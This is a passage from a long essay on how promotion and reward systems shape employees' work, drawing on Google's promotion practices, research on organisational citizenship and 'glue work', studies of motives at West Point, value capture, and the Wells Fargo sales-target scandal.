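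In February 2026, Google managers also began telling staff that AI use would count in that year's reviews, according to The AI Report's *Google Integrates AI Usage into Employee Performance Reviews Across All Departments*, which relays Business Insider. If managers measure how much engineers use AI instead of judging their results, engineers will have the same reason to inflate their use as the staff at MedTech had.

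It is unclear whether engineers at Google have chosen different projects since 2022. News reports cover the rules and the pay, and the former employees' accounts don't show the reform's effect. Lynch left four years before it, and Hickson wrote after it but described a decline over many years. Google also laid off staff soon after the reform, which may have made engineers more anxious to look important regardless of the promotion rules. A good test would measure how the time Google's engineers spent on maintenance changed after the reform, and compare that with the change over the same period at a company that kept its old system.

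### When the launch deserves the promotion

A committee that prefers launches may be right about their value. Suppose that a new product has a one in ten chance of adding $5 million, and that the same engineers could add $300,000 for certain by repairing an old one. The launch is worth $500,000 on average, even though nine in ten such launches would fail and make the team's work look wasted. Engineers can also underestimate launches because existing customers complain about faults, while people seldom ask for a product that doesn't exist yet, even if they would buy it. Lynch's machine-learning project would have automated a task that hundreds of people did by hand, so it may well have been worth more to Google than his repairs.

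The company can also learn about an employee's ability from a launch that loses money. In Madsen and colleagues' model, the best amount of risk-taking depends on both what the projects produce and how much the company gains by finding able people to promote. If a senior engineer's decisions will affect dozens of teams, choosing the right person may be worth a few disappointing launches. *Designing Career Concerns* (Madsen, Williams and Skrzypacz, 2020), an earlier presentation of the model, considers how critical the senior job is, how easily the company can replace someone who turns out to be a bad fit, and how well performance in the current job predicts performance in the next. The last question is difficult for both Google's critics and its defenders. An engineer who is good at launching panels may be no better than her colleagues at leading a team, and then the company has spent money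 on information it cannot use.

Executives may also know about priorities that engineers do not, such as a plan to replace the checkout. The software engineers Sean Goedecke and Lalit Maganti have publicly disagreed about how far an engineer should follow executives' attention. Executives' wider knowledge is a weaker defence in the case of Google Sheets, because Lloyd was in charge of the product and still found it a constant struggle to prioritise the improvements. His superiors might have had good reasons to prefer other projects, but in his account the prospect of promotion decided the matter.

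Former employees who write about promotion are also a selected group. An engineer who was promoted for repairing old code has little reason to publish an essay about it. Lynch wrote after being refused promotion twice. Lloyd's advice that start-ups hire engineers who are tired of promotion at bigger companies serves Lloyd's own interests as the founder of a smaller one. But people who won promotion with a useless launch are also unlikely to say so, which biases the published accounts in the opposite direction.

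*Leaving Google* (2021) describes an engineer's 17 years at the company, where he was happy to "quietly hack on interesting problems" without worrying much about career growth. He says Google was a good place to do this for people who could find the right corners to work in, but that others had very different experiences. His career shows that an engineer could stay for a long time without chasing promotion, but not that quiet work was a good way to get promoted.

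Promotion records would be better evidence than any of these essays, but they would be easy to misread. If 60% of promoted engineers had worked on launches, but so had 60% of all engineers, the records would show no link between launches and promotion. Even if promoted engineers had worked on launches much more often than others, the reason could be that managers give the most important launches to the engineers they already consider best. To separate the effect of the project from the effect of the person, a company would have to compare engineers with similar records who got different projects for reasons unrelated to their ability, such as which team had a vacancy.

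## Does unrewarded help cost an employee promotion?

Michael Lynch thought that helping a teammate at Google had hurt his chances of promotion. Management researchers call such help organisational citizenship behaviour, or citizenship for short. It means helping colleagues or the organisation beyond one's formal job. For example, an engineer at the online shop might teach a new colleague how the payment code works, or notice that two teams are building the same thing and get them to talk.

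Dennis Organ, who helped coin the term "citizenship", originally defined it partly as behaviour that the formal reward system does not directly recognise. In 1997 he dropped that condition and defined it as performance that supports the "social and psychological environment" in which people do their main tasks. The newer definition is more useful here because it doesn't assume that citizenship goes unrewarded, so researchers can test whether companies reward it.

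### Do helpful teams perform better?

Podsakoff, Whiting and colleagues (2009), in *Individual- and Organizational-Level Consequences of Organizational Citizenship Behaviors*, combined 38 samples of teams, branches and other units. They calculated the correlation, from −1 to 1, between a unit's citizenship behavior and its results, and adjusted the figures upwards to allow for imprecise measurement.

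| Result for the unit | Correlation with citizenship | Units |
|---|---|---|
| Overall performance | 0.43 | 2,750 |
| Customer satisfaction | 0.23 | 478 |
| Staff turnover | −0.22 | 936 |
| Costs | −0.52 | 54 |
| Profitability | 0.15 | 143 |

If citizenship and performance both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.43 means that about 64% of units with above-average citizenship also perform above average, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated. For customer satisfaction, the share is about 57%. The correlation with profit, the closest of these measures to value, could easily be zero. Profit also depends on markets that employees do not control, so a weak correlation is not very surprising.

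These correlations could arise because success makes people feel helpful. In an experiment that Podsakoff and colleagues describe, groups told that they had performed well rated themselves as better citizens than groups told the opposite, although the feedback was unrelated to their real performance. To check for this, Podsakoff and colleagues looked separately at the five studies that measured citizenship first and performance later. The correlation in those studies was 0.56, compared with 0.37 in studies that measured both at once. This is some evidence that help improves performance, but a good manager could make a team both helpful and successful, and measuring the two at different times would not reveal that.

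A second review from the same year, *Organizational citizenship behavior and performance* (2009), reports a lower correlation for groups, 0.29, and finds that it varies with circumstances. It can even be negative. Across 116 insurance agencies, those whose sales agents helped each other more had lower sales, perhaps because agents can't sell while they are coaching a colleague.

Trade unions provide a cruder test of the value of citizenship, or help beyond the job description, when they tell members to "work to rule" and do only what their jobs require. Bergeron (2025), in *Organizational Wives*, notes that production slows and factories occasionally shut down. So a company needs a good deal of citizenship to function, but an additional hour of it is not necessarily worth more than an hour of ordinary work.

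### What an hour of help costs the helper

In *The potential paradox of organizational citizenship behavior* (2007), the organisational psychologist Diane Bergeron argues that employees who spend time helping may hurt their own careers without meaning to, because time is limited and most reward systems favour people's main tasks.

Suppose Ruth spends 6 hours of a 40-hour week helping colleagues and saves them a total of 10 hours. The company gains 4 hours, but Ruth has 15% less time for her own projects, while her colleagues have more time for theirs. A manager who compares what each engineer finished will rate Ruth lower and the people she helped higher. She could make up the 6 hours in the evening, but Bolino (2026), summarising more than 25 years of research, associates citizenship with stress, overload and conflict between work and family.

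Bergeron and three colleagues tested the idea on the records of 3,680 employees at a professional services firm that rewarded people for outcomes. According to their abstract, which appears in Social Science Space's *The Cost of Being a Good Citizen* (2012), time spent on main tasks mattered more than time spent on citizenship for evaluations, raises, speed of advancement and promotion. Among employees who spent equal time on their main tasks, those who spent more time on citizenship got smaller raises and advanced more slowly. In her 2025 review, Bergeron adds that citizenship was associated with better performance evaluations at this firm, so managers apparently noticed the help and approved of it. An attorney she quotes says such work earns a pat on the back but "doesn't count for promotions or bonuses".

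Among employees who spent the same time on their main tasks, those who helped more still did worse. The theory doesn't explain this result, because if helping held people back only by taking time away from their main tasks, these employees should have done equally well. Helpers may have got less done in that time because colleagues kept interrupting them. Or the firm may have given internal committees and recruitment to people whom partners already considered less promising, in which case a slow career led to the citizenship and not the other way round.

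Managers may also take helping as a sign that someone is not serious about the job. In *Up to No Good?*, Bode, Rogan and Singh studied 1,379 employees of a consulting firm that offered staff the chance to work on social projects. They found that men who took part had significantly lower promotion rates, and argue that colleagues saw participants as less committed and a worse fit. They had expected the penalty to fall on men because this kind of work matches stereotypes of women.

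University careers also suggest that time is only part of the explanation. Bergeron, Ostroff and colleagues (2014), in *The dual effects of organizational citizenship behavior*, surveyed 622 faculty members at research universities. Service to their own university was associated with lower research productivity and worse career outcomes, but service to their profession was associated with better ones. Both take time away from research, but service to the profession also makes an academic known to people elsewhere who may later review her work or hire her. Another possible explanation is that journals and associations mostly invite people who are already successful.

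### Managers' recommendations and actual rewards

In other research, companies seem to reward citizenship rather well. Across 72 samples, Podsakoff and colleagues found a correlation of 0.60 between citizenship and managers' ratings of overall performance, slightly higher than the 0.52 for main-task performance.

Part of this correlation probably arises because, in most of the studies, the same person rated an employee's citizenship and her overall performance, and a manager who likes someone may mark her up on both. When different people did the two ratings, the correlation fell from 0.62 to 0.32. In a combined analysis of such studies, doing the main tasks well had the most weight in the overall rating (0.33), followed by citizenship that benefits the organisation as a whole (0.25), while helping individual colleagues had much less (0.09).

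The gap between what managers recommend and what employees get is even larger. Citizenship had a correlation of 0.77 with recommended rewards but only 0.26 with actual rewards. On the same bell-curve assumption, about 78% of employees with above-average citizenship would be recommended for an above-average reward, and 58% would receive one. The two correlations come from different sets of studies, so they do not show what happened to the same recommendations. But we would expect such a gap when a manager who has seen the help must fit awards into a fixed budget and defend them to managers who have not seen it.

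A correlation of 0.26 is still positive, so good citizens on average received somewhat more than other employees, but this does not prove that helping increased their rewards. Suppose strong engineers could finish 12 projects a year and weaker ones 8. The strong engineers spend a sixth of their time helping colleagues and finish 10, while the weaker ones help nobody and finish 8. If the helpers get bigger raises, citizenship will correlate with rewards, even though every helper would have earned more by helping less. Comparing employees cannot show what the same person would have earned if she had spent her time differently. This limits both Bergeron's evidence and that of Podsakoff and colleagues, although the bias may run in the opposite direction at a firm that gives internal work to its weaker staff.

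Allen (2006), in *Rewarding Good Citizens*, suggests that the type of help matters. She asked 440 people in various workplaces about their citizenship and their promotions. Those who did more for the organisation as a whole reported more promotions. But people who often helped individual colleagues and did little for the organisation reported fewer promotions than people who did little of either. Self-reports are weak evidence, and people in senior jobs have more opportunities to help the whole organisation. Still, the pattern fits the low weight that help to individuals had in the combined analysis. The head of engineering may hear about a guide Ruth writes that every team uses, but probably won't hear about an afternoon she spends helping one colleague.

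### Who ends up with the work that doesn't count?

Some unrewarded work has to be done by somebody, so a manager asks for volunteers rather than relying on spontaneous help. Economists call a task low-promotability if it helps the organisation but does little to advance the person who does it. Taking minutes and serving on a university committee are typical examples. When 48 faculty members at Carnegie Mellon ranked ways for a junior professor to spend 50 spare hours, about 90% put writing papers and speaking at conferences ahead of committee work.

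In *Gender Differences in Accepting and Receiving Requests for Tasks with Low Promotability*, Babcock, Recalde and colleagues (2017) studied who takes on work that does little to earn a promotion. They first looked at responses to an email in which a large public university asked 3,271 faculty members to volunteer for faculty senate committees. 2.6% of men volunteered, compared with 7.0% of women, and the difference remained after accounting for rank and field. Women may like committees more, so Babcock and colleagues then designed a task that nobody could enjoy.

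In one experiment, 150 students played a game in anonymous groups of three. Each group had two minutes for someone to click a button. If nobody clicked, everyone got $1. If somebody did, that person got $1.25 and the other two got $2 each. The students played ten rounds, changing groups between rounds. Each student wanted someone to click but preferred it to be someone else, and two-thirds of the clicks came in the last two seconds.

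A student's best choice depends on what she expects the others to do. If the chance that somebody else will click is q, she can expect 1 + q dollars from waiting, compared with $1.25 from clicking. A student who cares only about her own money should click if she thinks q is below a quarter.

Women clicked 3.4 times on average in the ten rounds and men 2.3 times. When Babcock and colleagues repeated the experiment with only men or only women in the room, the gap disappeared, and both sexes clicked about 2.7 times. This suggests that women clicked more in mixed groups because everyone expected them to volunteer, since greater generosity or caution would have made them click more in single-sex groups too. Men could wait for a woman to click when women were present, which would explain why they clicked more in all-male groups.

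In a third experiment, a fourth student saw photographs of the other three and asked one of them to click. Both men and women asked women more often. Over the ten rounds, women received about 11 requests each and men about 9, though with only four sessions that difference is borderline significant. Women who were asked clicked 76% of the time, compared with 51% for men. Men and women who were not asked both clicked 14% of the time.

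The direct evidence about expectations is weaker. When other students predicted who had clicked in the first experiment, they thought women were only about 2 percentage points more likely than men to have done so, while the real gap was 11 points. Babcock and colleagues reply that people are bad at stating their beliefs and that a small difference in expectations might be enough to change behaviour. The stakes were also less than a dollar, the players were mostly 18 or 19, and nobody's promotion was involved. So the experiments help to explain who does unrewarded work, but they do not measure how it affects promotion.

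The experiments also suggest a problem for any employee who ignores rewards, man or woman. In the third experiment, students had little information except a photograph, whereas Ruth's colleagues know that she agreed last time. Each time she says yes, she gives them another reason to ask her first, and the 6 hours a week may become 10. Bergeron's review describes a similar process, "job creep", in which help that was once a favour comes to be expected.

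Refusing to help may be harder for women. In research by Heilman and Chen that Bergeron cites, people rated women lower for refusing to help but did not rate men lower for it. Helping raised their opinion of men but not of women.

Even when a company officially rewards citizenship, women may get less than men for some kinds of help. At a US financial services firm, a committee rated employees' contributions beyond their jobs and awarded bonuses. Goizueta Business School's *The Subtle Bias in Workplace Recognition* (2026) describes a study of 492 of the firm's employees. Men and women both gained from volunteering for strategic work, such as redesigning the firm's processes. For mentoring, raising morale or helping at a food bank, men received a large reward and women received little. Yet the committee had equal numbers of men and women, according to Freeman Magazine, and the firm already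 used calibration to remove bias from its ratings.

At the consulting firm, by contrast, men seem to have lost out by doing similar work. One possible reason is that the financial firm had announced that such work counted, so nobody had cause to question the commitment of a man who did it. The outcomes also differ, since a firm can pay a bonus for mentoring without promoting the mentor.

Babcock and colleagues suggest that managers should assign tasks that count little toward promotion by turns or by lot instead of asking for volunteers. They add that when skills differ, a company should want these tasks to go to the people who are least good at the more important work. Asking for volunteers gives the tasks to whoever is most willing, who could easily be the best engineer on the team.

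### Glue work

Software engineers often call this "glue work", a term from the talk *Being Glue* by Tanya Reilly, then a principal engineer at Squarespace. It includes updating documentation, helping new colleagues settle in, and noticing tasks that everyone else has forgotten. Reilly regards it as technical leadership, and says that interviewers give candidates for senior jobs some credit for it. But it can limit the career of an engineer who does it before she is senior, or even push her out of the industry. Her manager may decide that she organises well but has not shown she can write difficult code, and organising leaves her less chance to show it.

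Rebecca Murphey, who also writes about software teams, explains how an engineer can get good ratings for glue work and still not advance. When ratings are decided, a manager may persuade colleagues that the work helped the team this year. But for promotion, the company compares the engineer with a written description of the next level, which may barely mention glue work. Bergeron reports the same pattern at the professional services firm, where good citizens had better evaluations but slower careers.

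In *Glue work considered harmful*, Sean Goedecke argues that companies deliberately leave glue work unrewarded because they want capable engineers to deliver features rather than spend their time making everything run more smoothly. He estimates that large technology companies operate at 20 to 60% efficiency and accept this in order to grow. An engineer who lifts her team to 80% will wear herself out, and the improvement will vanish when she stops. He advises engineers to do glue work only for projects they lead, because they will get the credit if those projects succeed.

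This is sensible career advice, and it fits Allen's finding that help with no visible link to the organisation's goals goes with fewer promotions. It is less convincing as an account of what companies want. Goedecke offers no measurements for his efficiency figures, and on average units with more citizenship perform better. Managers also recommend generous rewards for people who do this work, which would be odd if companies did not want it. It seems at least as likely that many companies would like to reward glue work but overlook it between the manager's recommendation and the final decision. Still, the insurance agencies show that he will sometimes be right.

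Fatima (2025), a senior engineer at Yelp, gave a talk about staying on course for promotion while doing glue work. She did more of the building on projects she had been coordinating, and taught other engineers enough that the team could take turns coordinating. Unlike refusing the coordination work, sharing it gets it done and leaves the team less dependent on one helpful person.

### Do promotions go to people who network?

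Socialising with the right people might win promotion even if helping colleagues does not. The usual evidence is a study by the management scholar Fred Luthans, *Successful vs. Effective Real Managers* (1988), which compared how managers spent their time with how quickly they had risen and how well their units worked. Networking was most closely related to rapid promotion and contributed least to effectiveness. Fewer than 10% of the managers were in the top third for both speed of promotion and effectiveness.

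The figure of "fewer than 10%" is close to what chance would produce. If promotion had nothing to do with effectiveness, a third of the managers in the top third for success would also be in the top third for effectiveness. That is one-ninth of all managers, or 11%. In a group of 180 it would be 20 people, and "fewer than 10%" means 17 or fewer. If companies promoted strictly by effectiveness, it would be 60. So the result suggests that promotion was roughly unrelated to effectiveness, not that being effective held managers back.

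Luthans also used "networking" more broadly than most people do, to cover dealing with outsiders such as customers and suppliers as well as socialising and office politics. A manager who spent her afternoons finding out why customers were leaving would count as a networker. His measure of effectiveness relied heavily on subordinates' views and morale, and subordinates might see little benefit from those conversations even if the company benefited.

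His measure of success is another problem, because he divided a manager's level in the organisation by her years there. A manager who joined at level 4 two years ago scores 2, while one who has climbed from level 1 to level 5 in ten years scores only 0.5. The newcomer counts as four times as successful without ever having been promoted. She may well network more than her colleagues because she has just arrived and needs to meet people.

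## Do employees who care little about rewards do worse?

Luthans looked at how managers spent their time, while other researchers have recorded what people wanted before their careers began and checked years later how far they got. People who set out to get ahead usually earn more and rise higher than people who don't. But among US Army officers, those who had gone to the military academy partly for the benefits it would bring them later did worse than those who mainly wanted to be officers.

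### Ten thousand cadets

Wrzesniewski, Schwartz and colleagues (2014), in *Multiple Types Of Motives Don't Multiply The Motivation Of West Point Cadets*, used surveys in which new cadets rated how much each of 31 reasons had counted in their decision to come to West Point. They used factor analysis, which finds answers that tend to go together, to identify two kinds of motive. Wanting to be an Army officer was an internal motive, roughly what other researchers call intrinsic, while wanting to get a good job later was an instrumental one. In a passage quoted in MindBlog's *Motivation not improved by multiple motives* (2014), the researchers admit that none of the questions fitted this distinction perfectly, and that none asked whether becoming a cadet was worthwhile for its own sake.

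The 11,320 cadets entered between 1997 and 2006, and the researchers followed them for 4 to 14 years, according to Pacific Standard's *Looking for a Promotion*. Cadets with stronger internal motives were more likely to graduate and become officers. They also received earlier recommendations for promotion and more often stayed in the Army beyond the five years they owed it, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Mixed Motives May Mess Up Motivation* reports. All these advantages were weaker among cadets who had strong instrumental motives as well. In simplified form:

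outcome = baseline + a × internal + b × instrumental − c × internal × instrumental

The more a cadet cares about later benefits, the less his wish to be an officer helps him. Adam Smith, Esq.'s *Do you love what you do really* (2014) describes a chart of cadets' chances of becoming officers. Among cadets who cared very little about later benefits, those who least wanted to be officers had about an even chance of becoming one, and those who most wanted it did better. Among cadets who cared a lot about later benefits, there was no clear difference between those who most and least wanted to be officers.

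Early promotion is the outcome closest to an office worker's career. Thomas Kolditz, one of the researchers, writes in BigSpeak's *Why You Lead Determines How Well You Lead* (2014) that adding external motives to internal ones cut officers' selection for early promotion by more than 20%. If 10 officers in 100 would otherwise have been selected, a 20% cut would leave 8. He calls external motives "leadership poison", which seems too strong for a difference of that size.

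The other two outcomes are harder to interpret. A cadet who went to West Point to get a good job may leave the Army after five years because a company has offered him one. He then counts as lacking persistence, although he got the good job he wanted. Promotion depended on supervisors' annual appraisals, and supervisors may favour officers who seem devoted to the service. The cadets' motives also weren't randomly assigned. A cadet who badly needed a secure job because his family was poor might have struggled at the academy for reasons unrelated to his motives.

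### People who want to get ahead

Research on ambition seems to suggest otherwise. Timothy Judge, a management professor at Notre Dame, and John Kammeyer-Mueller studied seven decades of records on about 700 gifted Americans. *Go-getters fall short in happiness and health, new study shows* (Chapla, 2012) reports that ambitious people attended better universities, had more prestigious careers and earned more, but did not necessarily lead more successful lives.

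Andrea Abele and Daniel Spurk (2009) measured more directly how much people wanted to advance. They asked 734 professionals about their career goals just after graduation, then again three and seven years later. Those who had most wanted to advance had higher pay and status after three years, after allowing for their subject, grades and sex. After seven years they were also less satisfied with their careers.

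These findings are compatible with West Point's, mainly because wanting to be an officer is itself a career ambition. A cadet who dreamed of becoming a general would probably have rated that motive highly. The Army study shows that people did better when they wanted the career they were entering than when they also wanted it as a route to something else. It doesn't show that officers indifferent to rank did best. The graduates with strong advancement goals wanted to rise in careers they had already chosen.

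The Army also sets pay by rank and length of service, so a lieutenant who cares about money can't negotiate a rise or move to a better-paid regiment, whereas a software engineer can negotiate or change employers. Some of the extra pay that ambitious people earn may therefore come from choosing better-paid jobs and asking for rises rather than from working better.

An engineer who loves the work and is indifferent to promotion might do her job as well as anyone and still earn less, because she never applies for a better-paid post or asks her manager to make a case for her. None of these studies compares employees like her with equally devoted colleagues who also want to be promoted, so they don't show how much less she would earn. The disadvantages they do suggest come mostly from opportunities she would not pursue, and she could pursue some of these without caring much about the outcome.

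### Do selfish people get ahead?

In *People with disagreeable personalities (selfish, combative, and manipulative) do not have an advantage*, Anderson, Sharps and colleagues (2020) tested whether office politics favours the ruthless, as employees who dislike it often suspect. They traced former students of American universities who had completed personality questionnaires about 14 years earlier, and measured each person's power at work by combining rank with influence over decisions. The first study had 457 participants, who described their own power, and the second had 214, whose colleagues also rated them.

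Disagreeable students had no more power 14 years later than agreeable ones. The estimated relationship between disagreeableness and power was 0.05 in the first study and 0.02 in the second, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. The top of the first study's confidence interval was only 0.14. Being disagreeable didn't help even in organisations with a combative culture. Extraverts, who are sociable and assertive, did gain power, with estimates of about 0.25 in both studies. If we treat 0.25 as an ordinary correlation between two bell curves, about 58% of people with above-average extraversion have above-average power.

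The second study suggests why disagreeable people were no more or less likely to gain power. Participants and their colleagues rated four kinds of behaviour, which correlated with power and with the earlier personality scores as follows.

| Behaviour at work | Power | Disagreeableness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political, such as building alliances with influential people | 0.49 | −0.09 | 0.37 |
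| Competent | 0.45 | −0.11 | 0.28 |
| Communal, such as caring about others' well-being | 0.36 | −0.23 | 0.21 |
| Aggressive, such as intimidating others | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.14 |

Intimidating others and being generous were both associated with having more power. Disagreeable people were more intimidating but less generous, so the two effects roughly cancelled out. Extraverts showed more of every behavior studied.

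The evidence linking behaviour to power is weaker than the evidence linking personality to power, because the same people rated behaviour and power at the same time. Colleagues may see someone as competent or generous partly because she is powerful. The participants had attended selective universities, and only about a third of those contacted for the first study took part.

Still, the results should reassure somebody who worries that being considerate will hold her back. Being considerate is different from doing other people's work for them, which was associated with slower promotion at the professional services firm Bergeron studied. The results are less reassuring for somebody who refuses to deal with influential people. Anderson and colleagues count ordinary persuasion as political behaviour, which would include an engineer telling a vice-president how many orders the checkout is losing.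 She can do that for the customers' sake, but if she avoids it because it feels like careerism, she may lose influence over the checkout as well as her promotion.

### What managers make of an interest in pay

Employers use pay to motivate people, but they sometimes dislike hearing that pay motivates them. In *Motivation Purity Bias*, Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa describe the case of Taylor Barnes, who emailed a start-up before her second interview to ask about the hourly pay and benefits. The hiring manager cancelled the interview, writing that her priorities were "not in sync with those of the company". A co-founder later apologised and offered her another interview.

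Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa ran four studies to test whether this reaction is common. In the last two, 486 managers who regularly hired people assessed a candidate for what they believed was a real firm. The candidate talked more about salary and benefits in some versions than in others. Across all four studies, talking more about such rewards made a candidate seem less interested in the work itself, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Experienced managers reacted the same way as newer ones.

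The inference was probably wrong. In the first study, business students wrote their own cover letters, and those who expressed more interest in pay and benefits also tended to express more interest in the work.

The effect on hiring is less certain than the effect on impressions. The hiring managers gave a candidate about 7 or 8 more points out of 100 for each extra point of apparent interest in the work, so a quarter-point drop implies a loss of roughly 2 points. But the researchers varied only what the candidate said about his motives. A manager who liked him for some other reason might have both assumed he loved the work and given him a high score. If so, the calculation overstates the penalty. Talking about pay had no detectable effect on hiring apart from this indirect one.

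A candidate who truly cares little about pay should therefore have a small advantage in interviews, if it shows. Many candidates don't express enough of their enthusiasm. Research by Woolley and Fishbach, described in Chicago Booth's *The Danger of Resentment and Social Exclusion*, found that candidates underestimate how much recruiters value people who find meaning in their work. Sneering at money doesn't help, though. Yan, Chai and Yam (2024), in *Demeaning extrinsic motivation leads to increased perceptions of hypocrisy*, found that people who disparaged extrinsic motives seemed more hypocritical than people who openly admitted them.

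### More unpaid work for people who seem not to mind

After the employee has the job, the same impression can lead to more demands on her time. Jay Kim, Troy Campbell and two colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Contemporary Forms of Exploitation*, asked people how acceptable it was to treat workers badly. Participants thought it more acceptable to ask a passionate employee to work unpaid, give up time with family or do demeaning tasks that weren't part of the job. They tended to assume that such a person would have volunteered anyway, or that the work was its own reward.

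Managers react similarly to loyalty. In *Loyal Workers Are Selectively and Ironically Targeted for Exploitation* (2023), Matthew Stanley and two colleagues asked managers about a fictional employee, John, whose company was short of money. Managers were more willing to give John unpaid extra hours and duties when they read that he was loyal. When they read that he had a history of accepting such work, they rated him as more loyal, which could lead to further requests.

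These experiments used imaginary employees, and a real manager might worry that a loyal worker would eventually quit. But the results are a reason to expect that an employee's indifference to pay will affect what her manager asks of her. In the economic models, a company also has reason to offer smaller bonuses to people who would do the work anyway. If Ruth's manager at the online shop knows that she can't bear to leave the checkout broken, he may ask her to fix it on Saturday, in her own time, so that she can spend her weekdays on the panel. She could refuse because she wants her weekends free, and still care no more about money or promotion than before.

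### Can a reward crowd out interest in the work?

So far Ruth's motives have stayed the same whatever her company rewards. Psychologists have doubted that motives are so independent of rewards since a 1971 experiment by Edward Deci, in which students solved puzzles over three days. One group was never paid, and the other was unexpectedly paid for each puzzle on the second day only. As Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa recount, the paid students worked harder than the unpaid group on the second day but less hard on the third. Deci concluded that payment had crowded out their interest in the puzzles.

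In 1999 Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan combined 128 such experiments. When people expected a reward for doing an interesting task, they later chose to spend less time on it, whereas praise led them to spend more. So the effect isn't limited to one group of students. But it concerns what people do in their free time after a reward has ended, and employees are seldom in that position. In Deci's original experiment, the biggest effect by far was that people put in more effort on the day he paid them.

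Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa cite later reviews to argue that rewards and interest in the work usually go together in paid jobs. In one of these reviews, a 2014 meta-analysis (a statistical combination of many studies), Christopher Cerasoli and two colleagues found that intrinsic motivation predicted performance more strongly when people had incentives than when they had none. This link was strongest when the incentive was indirect, like a salary, and somewhat weaker when pay depended directly on each piece of work.

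This limits what we can conclude from the puzzles, but it doesn't prove that bonuses leave interest intact. If a bonus makes every engineer a little less interested in the work, the most interested ones will still be the most interested and may still perform best, in which case intrinsic motivation will predict performance as well as before. To detect crowding out, researchers have to measure the same people's interest with and without the bonus, or compare groups randomly assigned to receive a bonus or not.

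People who want rewards more also tend to enjoy their work more. In one study that Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa cite, the correlation between striving for status and striving to get things done was 0.50. Assuming a bell curve, two-thirds of people who strive for status more than average also strive for accomplishment more than average. Derfler-Rozin and Pitesa also report higher correlations, of 0.64 to 0.80, between intrinsic motivation and wanting a job because it serves one's own goals in life. Those figures are less informative, because people who find their job personally important are likely to enjoy it almost by definition.

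The West Point result is compatible with these findings, because Wrzesniewski and colleagues compared people who had different motives under the same Army pay system, while Cerasoli's team compared the effect of intrinsic motivation under different incentives. An engineer probably has little reason to fear that a good salary will spoil her interest in the work, but she has more reason to worry if the company pays her for each repair and later ends those payments.

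### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a different way rewards can change people, which he calls value capture. Someone begins with values that are rich and hard to put into words. An institution offers her a simpler version, usually a number, and she comes to base her decisions on it instead of on her own values. For example, a man buys a fitness tracker to become healthier, then starts caring about his step count for its own sake and walks on an injured ankle to keep it up.

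Value capture differs from gaming. An engineer who games her score knows that the score isn't the same as useful work, but after value capture she has stopped noticing the difference or no longer minds it.

In *The Score* (2026), Nguyen asks why scoring systems are so enjoyable in games and so dispiriting in institutions. A player takes on a game's goal because the struggle is fun and drops it when the game ends, whereas an employee usually has no say in her performance measures and is held to them for years. Nguyen also argues that institutions favor numbers because people far away can understand them without knowing the context. An executive responsible for 4,096 people needs such numbers, but they leave out what only someone close to the work would notice, and Ruth will stop noticing it too if she adopts them as her own standard.

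The constructed example of the online shop shows how this differs from crowding out. Ruth ignored her bonus and split her effort between features and repairs because she cared about value. If a bonus crowds out half of that concern and she still ignores the money, she does half as much of each.

After value capture, she is as motivated as before, but she now works to raise her score. She does 2.5 units of feature work and no repairs, which is exactly as tiring as her old mix of the two.

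| Ruth | Effort on features | Effort on repairs | Value | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 1.5 | 2 | $12,500 | 7.5 |
| After crowding out | 0.75 | 1 | $6,250 | 3.75 |
| After value capture | 2.5 | 0 | $7,500 | 12.5 |

Her manager would see a problem in the second row, because her score has halved, and an improvement in the third. Abolishing the bonus wouldn't bring the repairs back either, since she isn't working for the money.

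Nguyen argues mainly from examples and philosophical analysis, so nobody knows how often this happens to employees. The salespeople in Larkin's research who gave up commission for a gold star may be an example, or they may simply have enjoyed competing all along. Michael Lynch more clearly escaped it. Even while he was working to impress Google's promotion committee, he knew he was doing it and could still tell which bugs he ought to have fixed.

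## What happens to employees who refuse to play along?

Ruth loses only part of her bonus by ignoring her score, whereas branch staff at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, could lose their jobs. For more than a decade, the bank set sales targets that many of them could not meet by selling products customers wanted. Thousands of employees got closer to the targets by opening accounts that customers had not asked for. Investigators later recorded what happened to employees who missed the targets, objected to them or cheated.

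The most reliable facts are those Wells Fargo admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Deferred Prosecution Agreement*, when it agreed in 2020 to pay $3 billion over its sales practices. The bank's independent directors had published their findings in Wells Fargo's *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017). Some of the allegations against five former executives in the *Notice of Charges for Orders of Prohibition* from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which regulates national banks, go further.

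### Eight products per household

Wells Fargo told investors that its success depended on cross-selling, or selling more products to existing customers. It regularly published the average number of products per household, which was about 6.2 at the end of 2013. Its goal was eight, and one slogan was "Going for Gr-Eight".

Carrie Tolstedt, who ran the branch network, and her head of planning set ambitious sales goals each year and passed them down to regions, branches and individual bankers. People at the bank called them "50/50 plans" because the planners expected only half the regions to meet them. Daily reports ranked managers by sales, and bonuses and promotion depended on the results.

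Each year's target started from the previous year's sales, including accounts that customers never used. Suppose a branch opened 1,000 accounts last year, 200 of which customers never used, and its target rises by 10%. A new manager who wants to sell only useful accounts has to raise sales of them from 800 to 1,100, or by 37.5%.

Employees called their methods "gaming". They forged signatures and moved customers' money into new accounts to make the accounts look active. Some replaced customers' phone numbers or email addresses so that the bank couldn't ask them about its service. One branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts. Consultants later identified about 1.5 million deposit accounts, opened between 2011 and 2015, that customers may not have authorised.

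The bonuses were too small to explain much of this. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn $250 a quarter, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Four extra sales a day over 60 working days is 240 sales, so each extra sale earned the banker about $2.30. The directors' lawyers read 1,341 records of investigations that had ended in dismissal or resignation, and found that employees often blamed pressure to sell and seldom mentioned the bonus. That excuse is convenient for them, but the small bonuses make it believable.

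### What happened to people who missed the target

The OCC alleges that Wells Fargo dismissed about 8,520 employees for poor sales performance between 2011 and autumn 2016. The bank admits that it dismissed just over 5,300 for sales misconduct involving customers over roughly the same period. One branch manager received a formal warning because her branch had reached 98% of its goal in one quarter and 90% in the next. In some areas, managers had to run between two rows of colleagues and announce their sales figures.

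Bankers had good reason to think cheating was safer than missing sales targets. Their managers could see sales in real time, but the bank hardly looked for fake accounts. According to the OCC, from July 2014 the bank's monitoring flagged about 30,000 employees a month for one suspicious pattern of transfers, and the bank investigated an average of three of them.

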